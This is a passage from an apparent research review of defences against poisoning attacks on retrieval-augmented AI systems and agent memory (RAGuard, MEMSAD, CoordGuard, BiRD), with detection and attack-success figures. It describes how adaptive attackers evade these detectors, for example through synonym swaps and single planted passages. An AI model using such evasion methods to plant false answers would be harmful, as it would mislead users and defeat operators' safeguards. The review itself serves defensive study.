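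Kumar and Sahaym also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences do not report a false-positive rate at the threshold used. Many of the attacks in those evaluations begin with a copy of the target question, which can make them easy to detect. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from one attack's passages, 93% of the passages were still retrieved, but the share that the filter RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. Xian and colleagues also included the question in all the medical attacks they built. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector, so it is unclear how much of the 98% would remain with different wording.

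### Agent memory and normalised embeddings

Some AI agents store notes from past sessions and retrieve them by embedding similarity, which gives an attacker another collection to poison. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) proposes checking each new entry before the agent stores it. All embeddings have length 1, so their norms carry no information. The detector averages two figures, the entry's highest cosine with any past query and its average cosine with all of them. It rejects the entry if this score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for a reference set of harmless entries.

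The reference set here consists of stored texts instead of queries, but the arithmetic is the same as in the simple correction. The weakness is that a useful memory should be close to the queries that users send.

In the main test, the memory held 1,000 synthetic entries. The detector raised no false alarms, with a 95% confidence limit of 0.4%, but it missed most of the planted entries. It caught 40% of those from MINJA, an attack that needs only ordinary conversation with the agent, and 20% from InjecMEM, which needs a single interaction. It caught none from AgentPoison, in which the attacker optimises a trigger phrase. It caught all of them when calibrated with queries containing the trigger, but a defender would rarely know the trigger in advance.

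Gowda proves that if an attacker gradually shifts an entry's embedding to lower its highest cosine with past queries, its retrieval score for the nearest of those queries also falls. The proof covers only the highest cosine, and the combined score keeps a weaker form of the guarantee. However, the attacker may not have to lower the retrieval score much, because the entry only has to stay in the top five, and an entry just above the threshold has to move only slightly.

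An adaptive attack confirmed this by replacing four or five words per entry with synonyms chosen to lower the detection score while keeping the entry retrievable. Between 80% and 100% of the altered entries escaped detection, with no measurable loss of retrieval. The attack reduced detection by less than these percentages suggest, because the detector had already missed most of the original entries. For InjecMEM, detection fell from 20% to zero. Adding a comparison of short character sequences, which synonyms change, raised InjecMEM detection to 60% for the original entries and 40% for the altered ones.

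### Planted passages that resemble one another

Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper released in October 2026, look for several planted passages working together. Passages that push the same false answer to the same question have to be close to the query, and they tend to be close to one another. Their detector, CoordGuard, examines the five retrieved passages and gives each pair the weight

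W(i, j) = cos(pᵢ, pⱼ) × min(cos(q, pᵢ), cos(q, pⱼ))

It rescales the weights within each query, links the pairs that stand out, and scores each linked group by its similarity, relevance and size. It can then remove the highest-scoring group every time, or only when that group's score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores from clean searches. Embeddings are normalised, so their length does not affect the scores.

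The researchers planted three passages for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, repeated the experiment with four random seeds, and had a language model write the answers. They also re-ran the defence from *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses each retrieved passage as a query and treats the passage as suspicious if the results are in much the same order as those for the user's query. Like a hub correction, it scores a passage partly by what lies close to that passage, not only by how close the passage is to the query.

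The table shows, in per cent, how often the system gave the attacker's answer when at least one planted passage was in the top five, and how often it answered correctly without an attack. The model named in each row supplied the embeddings for the check.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 32.8 |
| CoordGuard with e5, always removes a group | 16.7 | 19.2 |
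| CoordGuard with Contriever, always removes a group | 21.1 | 25.4 |
| CoordGuard with Contriever, above 80th percentile | 33.1 | 31.5 |
| CoordGuard with Contriever, above 95th percentile | 44.4 | 33.0 |
| BiRD, strict threshold | 18.2 | 22.2 |
| BiRD, looser threshold | 47.9 | About 30 |

Always removing a group is far too disruptive for ordinary use. With e5, this policy led CoordGuard to intervene on 90% of clean searches and delete about half of the retrieved passages. Genuine passages on one event or person also resemble one another, and most of the lost answers came from a single source whose passages formed the deleted group. A threshold makes the disruption manageable. In one setting, CoordGuard intervened on 10% of clean searches and 51% of attacked ones, but the attack still succeeded 32.5% of the time.

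Li, Guo and Xu tested attackers who generate several versions of each passage and keep those that lower the group's score. Against the defence that always removes a group, attack success rose only from 18.0% to 21.9%. With a 95th-percentile threshold, however, interventions fell from 33% to 13% of attacked searches, and success reached 50.5%. An operator who chooses a high threshold to protect accuracy is therefore the most vulnerable to an informed attacker. Li, Guo and Xu did not test an attacker who optimises passages against the whole defended system.

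CoordGuard is weakest when only one planted passage is retrieved. In a controlled test where it always removed a group, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time with one planted passage in the top five and 8.1% with three. An attacker can exploit this by planting one strong passage per subject, as in the single-passage GASLITE attacks.
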